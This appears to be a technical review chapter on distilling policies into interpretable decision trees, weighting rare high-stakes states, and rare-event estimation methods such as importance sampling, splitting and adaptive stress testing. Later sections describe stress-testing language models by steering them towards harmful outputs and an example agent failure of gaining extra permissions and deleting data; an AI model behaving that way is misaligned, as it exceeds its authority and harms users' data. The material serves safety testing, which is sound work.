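The version with the critic needs far fewer formulas for similar returns, and in the hardest task it does better with a third as many. It is less clear how much of this is due to the critic. Step 3 kept between 50% and 80% of the states, so the critic rejected at most half of them, and some of the reduction in formulas may come from the clustering. Comparing the versions at equal numbers of formulas would have given a clearer picture of the critic's effect.

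The criterion doesn't compare the student's action with the alternatives, and this matters for rare dangers. Suppose the vehicle's battery is nearly flat and every action is worth about −50. The method may add cells for this state because the value is low, although no action could improve the outcome. Now suppose a person is ahead and the student brakes, for a value of 9. The high value gives the method no reason to add a cell nearby, although a slightly different formula would make the vehicle run the person over. If the student drives on, the value drops to −90 and reveals the danger, provided that the critic has learned about it. To distinguish this case from the flat battery, the criterion would have to subtract the value of the student's action from the value of the teacher's, which is exactly VIPER's loss. Deproost and colleagues could already compute this difference, since the critic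 can score both actions.

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, ran into the same problem and found a partial way round it. Their teacher controls a simulated offshore wind farm, using real Belgian data. In every quarter-hour, the farm earns or pays money for deviating from the output it has sold, depending on whether the deviation helps to balance the grid. The student is a sum of curves, each depending on one or two features, which people can plot and inspect. Bruninx and colleagues weight its squared errors by a function ω of the return g that belongs to each record:

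$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\pi^*(s_j)-\hat\pi(s_j)\big)^2\,\omega(g_j)$$

where M is the number of records and s<sub>j</sub> is the state in record j. The raw return would be a poor guide. When the forecast has promised more wind than there is and the price is positive, the farm loses money whatever the controller does. So they subtract the return that a simple rule based on price thresholds would have earned in the same situation. What remains is the extra profit due to the teacher's skill. They cap outliers, scale the result to between −1 and 1, and apply an exponential, which keeps every weight above zero.

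The weights reduced the student's average cost from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt of capacity and quarter-hour. The teacher's cost was €0.21, and the cost without any control would have been €3.22. Fidelity didn't reveal the improvement, since R², the share of variance in the teacher's actions that the student explains, stayed at 0.57. The cost of the single worst quarter-hour, a more relevant measure for rare disasters, was €193.24 with and without the weights. The improvement came in ordinary operation, and it was much smaller than the gain from making the student less readable. An unweighted student with fifteen curves instead of seven reached an average cost of €0.36.

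Subtracting a baseline removes the situations that are bad for everyone, but the weight still doesn't measure stakes. If the teacher and the simple rule both brake for a person, the teacher earns no extra profit, and the record gets only a middling weight. If the teacher does worse than the simple rule, the extra profit is negative and the weight is smaller still, so the teacher's worst decisions count least, as with VIPER. That suits Bruninx and colleagues, who want a controller they can run on the farm. For an explanation, a weight based on the absolute difference would be better.

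### Why imitate at all?

All these methods use value to make imitation more profitable, which raises the question of why the student should imitate anything. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do without a teacher and search for the small tree with the highest return. Their program, OMDT, solves

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

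where x<sub>s,a</sub> is how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and R is the reward for the move from s to s'. Constraints ensure that these frequencies match the environment's dynamics and that a tree of the given size could produce the actions. No extra weights are necessary. Each state counts as often as the tree itself reaches it, and each action by what it earns.

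With at most eight leaves and two hours of computing, OMDT matched or beat VIPER in 11 of 13 small environments. The largest differences were in tasks that need a coordinated set of rules. On a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into holes, VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68 (0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible policy). VIPER's teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the lake, and the tree used leaves to copy it there. But the tree was too small to follow the whole route, so it never reached that side, and it had too few other leaves to avoid the holes on the left. A Q-gap can't prevent this, because it measures what is at stake in a state, not whether the student will ever reach it.

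OMDT needs a complete table of the environment's transitions. In the largest environment in the comparison, which had 2,424 states, VIPER scored 0.80 and OMDT 0.43. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach by alternating between evaluating a tree and searching for a better one, which breaks the problem into smaller parts. In a test with 4,093 states, an hour of computing raised the score from OMDT's 0.05 to 0.64, but SPOT needed a first tree from OMDT to reach that score and did worse than OMDT in some other tests. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves trees gradually with the gradient methods usually used to train neural networks, and reports results competitive with VIPER's.

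This is a convincing objection to extracting replacements. Xiong and colleagues argue that the best readable policy may behave differently from a black-box policy, so imitating the black box can be counterproductive. Where a good model of the environment exists and the reward includes the harms that matter, an engineer who wants a readable controller should first try optimising one directly. Vos and Verwer's eight-leaf trees came close to the best possible return in 8 of the 13 environments, so there is little reason to use a network in those.

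The objection doesn't apply when the extracted tree is meant to explain the teacher. A directly optimised tree is built without the teacher's actions. If the reward penalises collisions and the features allow it, the tree will brake for crouching people whether or not the network in the vehicle does. Even the wasted leaves on the frozen lake are useful as explanation, because the teacher does cross the right-hand side and they describe its behaviour there, although an agent following the tree would fall into the water before reaching it. In small environments, a tree can also copy the teacher exactly. Vos and Verwer tested a tool that does this. For a robot in a world of 125 positions, it produced a tree with 68 decision nodes, where seven were enough for an equally good policy. Someone choosing a controller would take the smaller tree, but an accident investigator needs the larger one because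 it reproduces the decisions of the network that was driving.

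## Reaching states that ordinary runs almost never visit

No weight can make up for missing records. A student fitted with weights w minimises

$$L(\hat\pi) = \sum_s d(s)\,w(s)\,\ell(s,\hat\pi)$$

where d(s) is the share of records that show state s and ℓ is the loss in that state. If d(s) is zero, the term is zero for every possible weight. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, state the same limit for students that learn from a teacher's labels on their own runs: if a situation has zero probability in those runs, the training objective contains no term for it. A tree still assigns an action to the missing state, because every state falls into some leaf. Someone reading the tree sees a rule there that looks like any other, although no record supports it.

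Their proposition also implies that if the teacher never takes some action in a group of states that the student can't tell apart, no reweighting of the teacher's labels makes the best-fitting student take it. In their experiments, the teacher saw an enlarged crop of each image and answered at once, so it never used a zoom tool. Students trained with four published methods saw only the full image. They used their own zoom tool on 7% to 59% of questions, although the model they started from had used it on every one. In the warehouse, if the teacher never brakes for crouching people, no weighting can produce a rule to brake for them.

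Collecting rare states from ordinary runs takes a lot of data. If a state makes up one record in 10,000, a sample of 300,000 records will contain 30 examples on average, but nearly half of such samples will contain fewer. For a 95% chance of at least 30 examples, you need about 395,000 records. The examples may also be near-copies of each other. If the rare state is an encounter with a person and each encounter lasts ten steps, 30 records come from about three encounters, and collecting 30 separate encounters takes three million records on average.

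### Sampling rare situations on purpose

Importance sampling is a way to measure something rare without waiting for it. An engineer draws situations from a distribution q that favours the rare ones, runs the agent in each, and multiplies each result by p/q, where p is the situation's ordinary probability. This likelihood ratio is the importance weight. It gives the right answer on average because q cancels:

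$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

Here f(x) is the quantity of interest, for instance 1 if a run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's runs divide in the same proportions as the records, and the teacher hits every crouching person and nobody else. The engineer simulates 1,000 runs, half of which include a person.

| Situation | Ordinary probability p | Chosen probability q | Weight p/q | Runs | Collisions |
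|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |
| Person standing | 0.00098 | 0.25 | 0.00392 | 250 | 0 |
| Person crouching | 0.00002 | 0.25 | 0.00008 | 250 | 250 |

The estimate is 250 × 0.00008 / 1,000 = 0.00002, which is the true collision rate. Its typical error is about 5%, because the number of crouching people varies from sample to sample. Ordinary sampling would produce no collisions in 98% of batches of this size and would need about 17 million runs for the same precision.

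The method works only if q gives some probability to every situation in which the event can happen. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) guarantee this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by mixing the original distribution into q. The ideal q would contain only the runs that end in a collision, in their ordinary proportions. Every sample would then give the exact probability of a collision, but writing down this q requires already knowing that probability.

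### How a few huge weights ruin an estimate

Now suppose the teacher also hits people who carry a large box. They are as common as crouching people, but the engineer didn't think of them, and their probability under q is one in a million. The true collision rate is then 0.00004, and each sampled box carrier gets a weight of 0.00002 / 0.000001 = 20.

In 999 batches out of 1,000, no box carrier appears and the estimate is 0.00002, half the true value. In the remaining batch, one box carrier adds 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, and the estimate is about 500 times too high. The average over many batches is correct, but the estimate from a single batch is unreliable.

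The usual warning sign is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average with the same variance, if the recorded values themselves are about equally variable. With 1,000 equal weights it is 1,000. If one of those weights rises from 1 to 1,000, it drops to about 4. For the 250 collisions with crouching people it is 250, and it falls to barely above 1 when a single box carrier joins them.

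The same formula applies to training weights. In the warehouse, the Q-gap weights reduce 100,000 records to an effective sample size of about 11,300, because 98 of the records have a weight of 99.

An estimate can be badly wrong even when its effective sample size is high, although a low value reliably indicates a problem. In the box-carrier example, the effective sample size was high, at 250, in exactly those batches where the estimate missed half the collisions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that observed weights cannot rule out routes to an event that the samples missed. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, looked for toxic endings from a small story-writing model. One of their variants had an effective sample size of 4,085, more than five times that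 of any other method in the comparison, but 91% of its runs found no toxic story.

Defensive sampling, which draws part of the sample from the ordinary distribution, limits the damage. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it to estimate rare errors of language models. If a tenth of the sample comes from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This reduces the harm when a box carrier appears, but doesn't make one appear any sooner in practice.

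Large weights are more likely in long runs because, as Yang and colleagues stress, a run's weight is the product of the ratios at its steps. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 9,100.

### Correcting the frequencies or leaving them distorted

Multiplying by p/q is necessary when measuring a rate, but it is counterproductive when training a student. In the example above, it gives the 250 crouching runs a combined weight of 0.02 out of 1,000, or 0.002%, the same share that the two original records had. The training data then contains many more crouching people, but there is no more reason to give them a leaf. An engineer who staged these runs to get a rule into the tree should leave them over-represented.

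Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals of a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how likely failure is. Only the third requires weighting the samples to restore the true frequencies. A method that is good at finding failures can be useless for estimating how likely they are, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about language models.

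Over-representing rare states causes a problem when a leaf mixes states in which the teacher acts differently. Suppose a small tree has one leaf for all close objects. In ordinary records these are nearly always shelves, and the teacher drives on in 99% of cases. In a staged dataset with 1,000 shelves and 2,000 standing people, the majority action in that leaf is to brake. Using this tree in place of the teacher would be slow but safe, but someone reading it would wrongly conclude that the teacher brakes for shelves. The remedy is to grow the tree on the distorted data, then use the weights p/q to work out how often the teacher takes each action in each leaf under ordinary conditions, and print those shares next to the rule.

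### Starting from chosen states

The simplest way to reach a rare state is to start the agent in it. A simulator that can restore a saved state can also start from an edited one, such as one with a person two metres ahead or a wet floor. The engineer then records what the agent does. Making small random changes to ordinary starting states takes less planning, but most of the resulting runs never reach a rare high-stakes state.

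When the policy is a decision tree, a verification program can choose the starting states. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that each leaf of a tree covers a box in the state space and has a single action. The program cuts the set of possible starting states along the leaves, moves each piece forward one step under its action, and repeats this until some piece leaves the safe region. By then it is too late to act, so the program traces the violating piece back several steps. The tree then trains further, with half of its episodes starting in the regions found this way and half in the usual ones. König and colleagues don't correct for the over-representation of these regions, since they want the tree to learn from it.

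In tests of trees extracted with VIPER on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, one tree had a nearly perfect average return but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including one of those states.

Over 48 runs on CartPole, the average number of steps that the program could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 when the procedure started from the traced-back regions, and to at least 85.2 when it used ordinary starts. In a second task, where a car has to swing out of a valley, starting from the traced-back regions produced fully verified trees in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for ordinary starts. However, the average return on CartPole fell from 496 to 423, and no tree there was proved safe for the full 200 steps. The method also requires exact knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

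König and colleagues repair a tree, but there is no teacher policy for it to explain. In policy extraction, the same regions would be good places to ask the teacher for labels, with the states there marked as hypothetical, like those from DAgger.

Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, extracted a tree from staged situations. Their teacher is a language model that supervises a simulated warehouse robot and decides whether the robot should replan, wait or call a human when it is stuck. They built 200 layouts with parked vehicles, crossing pedestrians and sealed passages. In 49 of these, calling a human was the only solution. They then replayed each episode once for every intervention, replacing that intervention with "continue". They counted an intervention as needed if the robot failed or arrived clearly later without it, and as harmful if the robot did better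 without it.

These replays removed one of the language model's habits from the tree. The model's first answer to a pedestrian on the route was to wait. After ten such waits had proved unnecessary or harmful and none had proved needed, the program retired the rule and asked the model again, with that record in the prompt. The finished trees handled 18, 19 and 18 of 20 new layouts correctly, while the language model alone averaged 16.3 and handwritten rules handled 18. The tree is therefore a good replacement for the language model, but it doesn't show the model's initial tendency to wait for pedestrians.

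### Searching in stages

If nobody knows which states to stage, a program can search for them. The cross-entropy method does this by shifting the sampling distribution a little at a time:

1. Draw situations from the current distribution and run the agent in each.
2. Keep the share that came closest to failure.
3. Fit a new distribution to those and repeat.

Suppose people step into the aisle at an average distance of 10 metres from the vehicle, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the vehicle hits anyone who appears within 3 metres. A collision then happens about once in 4,300 encounters. If the engineer simulates a round of encounters, resets the mean to the average of the closest tenth, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the mean falls to about 6.5 metres after one round and 3 metres after two. About half of the simulated encounters then end in a collision.

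Multilevel splitting, including the well-known subset simulation, keeps the ordinary distribution but copies promising runs. *SCARCE* (2026) describes this as breaking a tiny probability into a product of moderate ones. Suppose a tenth of runs bring the vehicle within five metres of a person, a tenth of those within three, a tenth of those within one, and a tenth of those to a collision. The collision probability is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The engineer simulates 1,000 runs, saves the hundred or so that pass the first level, continues each about ten times with fresh randomness, and repeats this at every level. This produces about 100 collisions from 4,000 partial runs, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would produce 0.4 on average. These collisions are less useful for training a student than 100 independent ones, because many share the same early history.

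Liu and colleagues adapted splitting to language models. Their method keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, stops at intervals to sort them into groups, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It does this by copying texts in sparse groups and dropping texts in crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped, but its precision depends on the grouping. When the method grouped texts by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity score later, it was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With the toxicity score alone, it was less than half as efficient, because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first words.

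Both methods need a measure of progress towards failure. Distance to a person works well in a warehouse, but it is much harder to measure how close an agent has come to deleting the wrong database.

### Letting a second agent control the environment

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause failures in the system under test. Lee (2018) applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The second agent controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of pedestrians, while the system under test acts as usual. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the probabilities' product, so the best-scoring run is the most likely route to a failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States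 from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional extra term that makes near misses score better than harmless runs.

Lee also describes a version that searches for failures that one system has and another avoids. For policy extraction, the two systems could be the teacher and the tree. The search would return situations where only one of them crashes, which are exactly the ones missing from the training data.

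*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied this method to a commercial self-driving truck system, along with a second method that uses a diffusion model to generate failures. Both found failures where ordinary random testing had found none.

### Learning from agents that fail more often

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures using only a record of whether each run failed, with no measure of progress. They tested a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so its own failures were far too few to learn from. They instead learned from the failures of its earlier versions, which had fallen often.

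Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on records from the agent's training. The network predicted the probability f of a failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 race tracks or 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest f, and repeated this until the agent failed.

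To estimate the failure rate, they accepted each random starting condition with probability √f, where f is the chance that a run from that start fails, and divided the result by √f. The square root appears because runs from the same start can end differently. If p is a start's ordinary frequency and q is its frequency in the test runs, the variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p²f/q, which is smallest when q is proportional to p√f. A start that is 100 times as likely to fail as another therefore gets only ten times as many runs, relative to its ordinary frequency.

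| Goal | Agent | Episodes, random testing | Episodes, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure (median of five agents) | Car | 1,000 | 5 |
| First failure (median of five agents) | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, 95% of the time | Car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, 95% of the time | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the median saving was a factor of about 3,100 for finding a failure but only 34 for measuring the failure rate. Measuring the rate is harder because it requires covering every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence of good coverage. That is fair because they had measured the humanoid's true rate over 20 million episodes, but engineers who need the predictor can't run that many episodes to make the same check.

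A simpler alternative was to retry the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked well for the humanoid, but in one case it never found a failure, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but still failed from others.

The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. In the warehouse, early versions of the vehicle probably hit people in every posture, so a predictor trained on those versions would at least send the teacher towards people. But if the final network's trouble with crouching people came from something it learned late in training, nothing in the predictor's training data would lead it to favour crouching people over standing ones.

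### Rare failures of language-model agents

Newer methods for language models often change the model instead of its environment. Angell and colleagues sample from versions of a model that they have steered towards harmful answers, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model. Yang and colleagues adjust the model's internal parameters for the same purpose and need no starting examples of the failure. Their search follows a separate signal that only has to rise as the failure becomes more likely. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be how readily the agent issues a delete command, since the failure requires one.

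They tested this on events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events, those rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the error stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repetitions, which is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. But the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were properties of short texts, so the results are still weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

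An engineer can use an altered copy of the teacher to reach unusual states, but must then run the original model on each state and record its action for the student to learn from. Otherwise the student would learn to imitate the copy's sabotage. This step is unnecessary when only the environment is changed, because the recorded actions are still the teacher's own.

Researchers can also reach rare states more directly when the agent uses tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) runs an agent in simulated software environments and injects one tool fault at a chosen point, either with an explicit error message or silently. The history before the fault comes from an actual run of the agent, so the resulting state is more believable than one written from scratch. *ProbeAgent* (2026) builds new executable tests from existing benchmark tasks and checks the reference solutions and grading programs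 before it counts a failure, because an agent can't be blamed for failing an impossible task.

### Impossible states, repeated failures and missing hazards

Any method that edits or searches for states can produce impossible ones. A simulator can place a person inside a shelf, and the teacher will still output an action. The resulting record then takes up space in a small tree with a situation that will never occur. Uesato and colleagues avoided this for the humanoid by taking starting poses from a separately trained agent's runs, excluding those that ended in a fall. König and colleagues' program can raise false alarms because it slightly overestimates the set of reachable states. They checked this by simulation in the valley task, and 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof did contain a real failure. If the teacher has memory, the engineer also has to restore a plausible history,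 because what a position means can depend on how the agent reached it.

A possible state is still useless if every action in it has the same result, because the teacher's choice is then no evidence of how well it handles danger. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that stress testing tends to produce failures that no driver could avoid, such as a pedestrian who walks into the side of the car. Moving back a few seconds, as König and colleagues do, often gives a state where the choice still mattered.

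Corso and colleagues also report that the search keeps finding the same type of failure. This happens because the program is designed to maximize its reward, and once one kind of crash gives the highest reward, looking for another kind brings no benefit. The dataset would then contain a thousand records of crouching people and none of people carrying boxes. Corso and colleagues obtained more varied failures by adding domain knowledge to the reward. It also helps to group the failures by cause before adding them to the training data, limit the number from each group, and search again with the known groups excluded.

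A search can find only hazards that the simulator contains. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users generally choose the parameters of test scenarios themselves rather than taking them directly from crash records. Adding parameters makes the search harder, because ten parameters with ten values each allow ten billion scenarios. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) use subset simulation to test self-driving systems, and they name the large number of dimensions as a key limitation.

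The simulator's physics can be wrong too. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search for failures in a crude simulator that needs little compute, then adapt them to a detailed one. This takes far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start, but it can still miss failures that exist only in that simulator.

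Errors in the ordinary probabilities p carry over into any corrected estimate. If crouching people are ten times as common in the real warehouse as in the model, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, however many runs the engineer adds. A training set that over-represents rare states is less affected by this error because it doesn't use p, but it is just as affected by a missing hazard. If every simulated person stands upright, the teacher will brake in all of the staged runs, and the tree will have a well-supported rule to brake for people. Accident and near-miss reports are the best protection against missing hazards, since they can reveal that posture should have been a parameter.

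## Setting the strength of the weights for a small model

Once the dataset contains the rare states, an engineer has to decide how much more they should count than ordinary ones. The answer depends on the size of the student. The weights largely determine which states a small student, such as a decision tree with thirty leaves, gets wrong, but they barely change a student that can match the teacher in every recorded state.

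### One leaf with 5,100 states

Suppose a small tree for the warehouse vehicle sends all 100 person states to the same leaf as 5,000 ordinary states, because they all contain a close object. The tree's other leaves match the teacher. The teacher brakes for 98 of the people and drives on for the two who are crouching.

Without weights, 5,002 records in this leaf favour driving on and 98 favour braking, so the leaf's action is to drive on. VIPER's Q-gap weights give the 98 braking records a total weight of 98 × 99 = 9,702, the ordinary records 5,000 and the crouching records zero, so the action changes to braking.

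| Tree | Errors in ordinary states | Errors in person states | Overall fidelity | Fidelity in person states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0 | 98 | 99.9% | 2% |
| Weighted | 5,000 | 2 | 95.0% | 98% |
| One further split | 0 | 2 | 99.998% | 98% |

The weighted tree is the better of the first two for replacing the teacher. A needless stop loses one point and a collision loses 99, so the tree loses 5,000 points through needless stops but avoids losing 9,702 in collisions. As an explanation, it has a new fault because it misrepresents the teacher as braking in 5,000 states where the teacher drives on.

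One more split, on a feature that separates people from shelves, repairs both errors. The weights also make this split more likely, because they raise the leaf's Gini impurity from 0.038, which is almost pure, to 0.449. A program that always makes the split that most reduces impurity will therefore reach this leaf much sooner. If the tree has already reached its leaf limit, the new split has to replace another. Removing the earlier rule about speed, for example, would add 500 errors and bring overall fidelity to 99.5%.

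Sometimes no split can help, because the student lacks the necessary input. In the sloping aisle, the tree knew only the vehicle's position, and 900 of the records at the centre were labelled "straight" and 100 "steer left". If an engineer gives the slope records a weight of 10, the tree always steers left in the centre, which is correct on the slope but wrong in the other nine out of ten steps. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) derives the more general result that a low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent.

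### Why weights wear off in large networks

Much of the research on weighting concerns large neural networks, and its best-known result is that weights can lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights shifted the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that the networks labelled "dog" no longer depended clearly on the weights.

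These networks could classify every training image correctly, so they had no errors left to move from one class to the other. The usual training loss for a correctly classified record shrinks roughly as e<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the margin by which the right answer wins. A weight w does no more than shift that margin:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

Even a weight of 256 shifts the margin by only 5.5, and margins keep growing as training continues. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that all the demonstrations for networks used losses with this exponential tail. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), agreed with Byrd and Lipton.

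Weights still change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70.

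A tree small enough to read resembles a network that stops training early. It grows one split at a time and stops after a few dozen, so it leaves out any rule that would have come later. An unrestricted tree with suitable features eventually matches every record whatever the weights, so the weights affect only which splits come first.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied models between these extremes. For a linear model with fewer inputs than records, they derived the weight ρ that gives a rare and a common class the same error rate:

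$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

Here π<sub>+</sub> and π<sub>−</sub> are the shares of the rare and the common class, and δ is the number of inputs per record. With plenty of data, δ is close to zero and the formula gives the usual ratio of the two shares. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one input for every five records, the weight is 7 instead of 4. Once δ reaches twice the rare class's share, no weight equalises the errors. The derivation assumes normally distributed data and a squared loss, and a tree has no direct equivalent of δ, so these numbers don't apply directly to trees. The result is still a good reason to retune the weights whenever the amount of data or the number of leaves changes.

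### Weighting by rarity

An engineer can also weight states by how rare they are, without any Q-values. In *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2025) studied this for students that fit their data badly. They compressed up to two million records of a simulated robot into 256 artificial ones and trained a network on those. One kind of source data came from medium to expert policies, and the other from random to medium policies, which reach more varied states. The scores below are returns, scaled so that an expert policy scores 100.

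| Robot | Expert data, full | Varied data, full | Expert data, compressed | Varied data, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 53.1 | 45.1 | 22.0 | 35.9 |
| Hopper | 99.0 | 93.0 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| Walker2D | 107.2 | 84.6 | 42.1 | 55.0 |

Expert data worked better for a student that could fit them closely, and varied data worked better after compression, although the difference for Hopper is small. Lei and colleagues saw the same reversal during ordinary training for HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Varied data gave the higher return while the training loss was high, and expert data did once the loss was low.

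To explain this, they divide states into pivotal ones, which the expert visits, and surrounding ones, which it never visits. The pivotal error ε is the student's disagreement with the expert in pivotal states. The surrounding error ε<sub>μ</sub> is the probability that a student in a surrounding state will still be in one at the next step. Under an extra assumption about how often the student visits the expert's states, the difference in return satisfies

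$$|J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)| \le (\varepsilon_\mu T+3)\,\varepsilon\,T\,R_{\max}$$

where R<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward per step. A student with almost no pivotal error hardly ever leaves the expert's states, so it matters little what it would do elsewhere. A student with a large pivotal error leaves them often, and its return then depends on finding a way back. The bound itself is very loose. In one of the paper's own examples, with 1,000 steps, ε = 0.01 and ε<sub>μ</sub> = 0.5, it allows a difference of about 5TR<sub>max</sub>, although no two policies can differ by more than 2TR<sub>max</sub>. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

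Lei and colleagues then weighted each record by

$$w(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a)}{d(s)^{\tau}}$$

where d(s) is an estimate of how common states like s are in the data. With τ = 0.1, the average score over six datasets rose from 35.3 to 38.8. Of the three values they tried, the best was 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.1 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2D, so there is no universal setting.

A correction this mild would not restore the braking rule in the warehouse. Ordinary states outnumber person states by 999 to 1, so the correction gives person states a weight of 999<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 2, but the mixed leaf switches to braking only at a weight of about 52. The square root of inverse frequency, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe as a robust choice for networks, gives a weight of about 32, which is also too low.

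For an explanation, density weighting has one clear advantage over the Q-gap: it doesn't depend on the teacher's values, so the two crouching records gain as much weight as the other person records. But rarity is a poor measure of stakes, and a sensor glitch that occurs twice in 100,000 records would gain just as much. A sensible compromise is to apply a mild density factor only to states already selected by some measure of harm.

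### Exponents, caps and floors

The simplest way to adjust Q-gap weights is to raise them to a power. In the warehouse, an exponent of 0 removes the gap's effect and an exponent of 1 gives VIPER's weights.

| Exponent | Weight of a braking record | Share of total weight, braking records | Action of the mixed leaf | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | Drive on | 100,000 |
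| 0.5 | 9.9 | 1.0% | Drive on | 92,800 |
| 0.75 | 31 | 3.0% | Drive on | 54,000 |
| 1 | 99 | 8.9% | Brake | 11,300 |
| 1.5 | 985 | 49% | Brake | 405 |

The leaf's action changes to stopping when the weight exceeds 5,000/98, or about 51, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.86. At that weight, missing one person counts as much in the fit as about 51 needless stops.

The last column shows what stronger weights cost in reliability. For an exponent of 1, the effective sample size is

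$$\frac{(99{,}900 + 98\times 99)^2}{99{,}900 + 98\times 99^2} = \frac{109{,}602^2}{1{,}060{,}398} \approx 11{,}300$$

Even this figure is optimistic, because the 98 braking records may come from only ten encounters. If the battery happened to be low in most of them, a heavily weighted tree could well split on the battery instead of the person.

Capping the weights limits this problem, but a cap below 51 would also switch the mixed leaf back to driving on. A cap lowers every weight above it, whether that weight reflects a real danger or an error in the Q-values. In the earlier example, a faulty critic gave 1,000 empty-aisle states a weight of 100. A cap of 20 reduces those states' share of the total weight from 48% to 17%, but it also reduces the braking records' share from 4.7% to 1.6%.

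A floor does the opposite and keeps records from dropping out of the fit. For instance, adding 1 to every Q-gap would give the crouching records a weight of 1 instead of 0. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) uses floors in a program that turns controllers for probabilistic models into small trees. The program can weight a state by how often simulated runs visit it, an idea that goes back to *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015). States that the simulation never visits get a weight of 0.000001. That is enough to keep them in a tree that must represent every decision exactly, but it has almost no effect on a small tree.

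The program can also use the gap in Q-value between the best and worst actions, or a measure called agency. For a task such as reaching a goal, agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of success any behaviour could achieve from a given state. It therefore includes the effect of repeated mistakes, which a single Q-gap leaves out.

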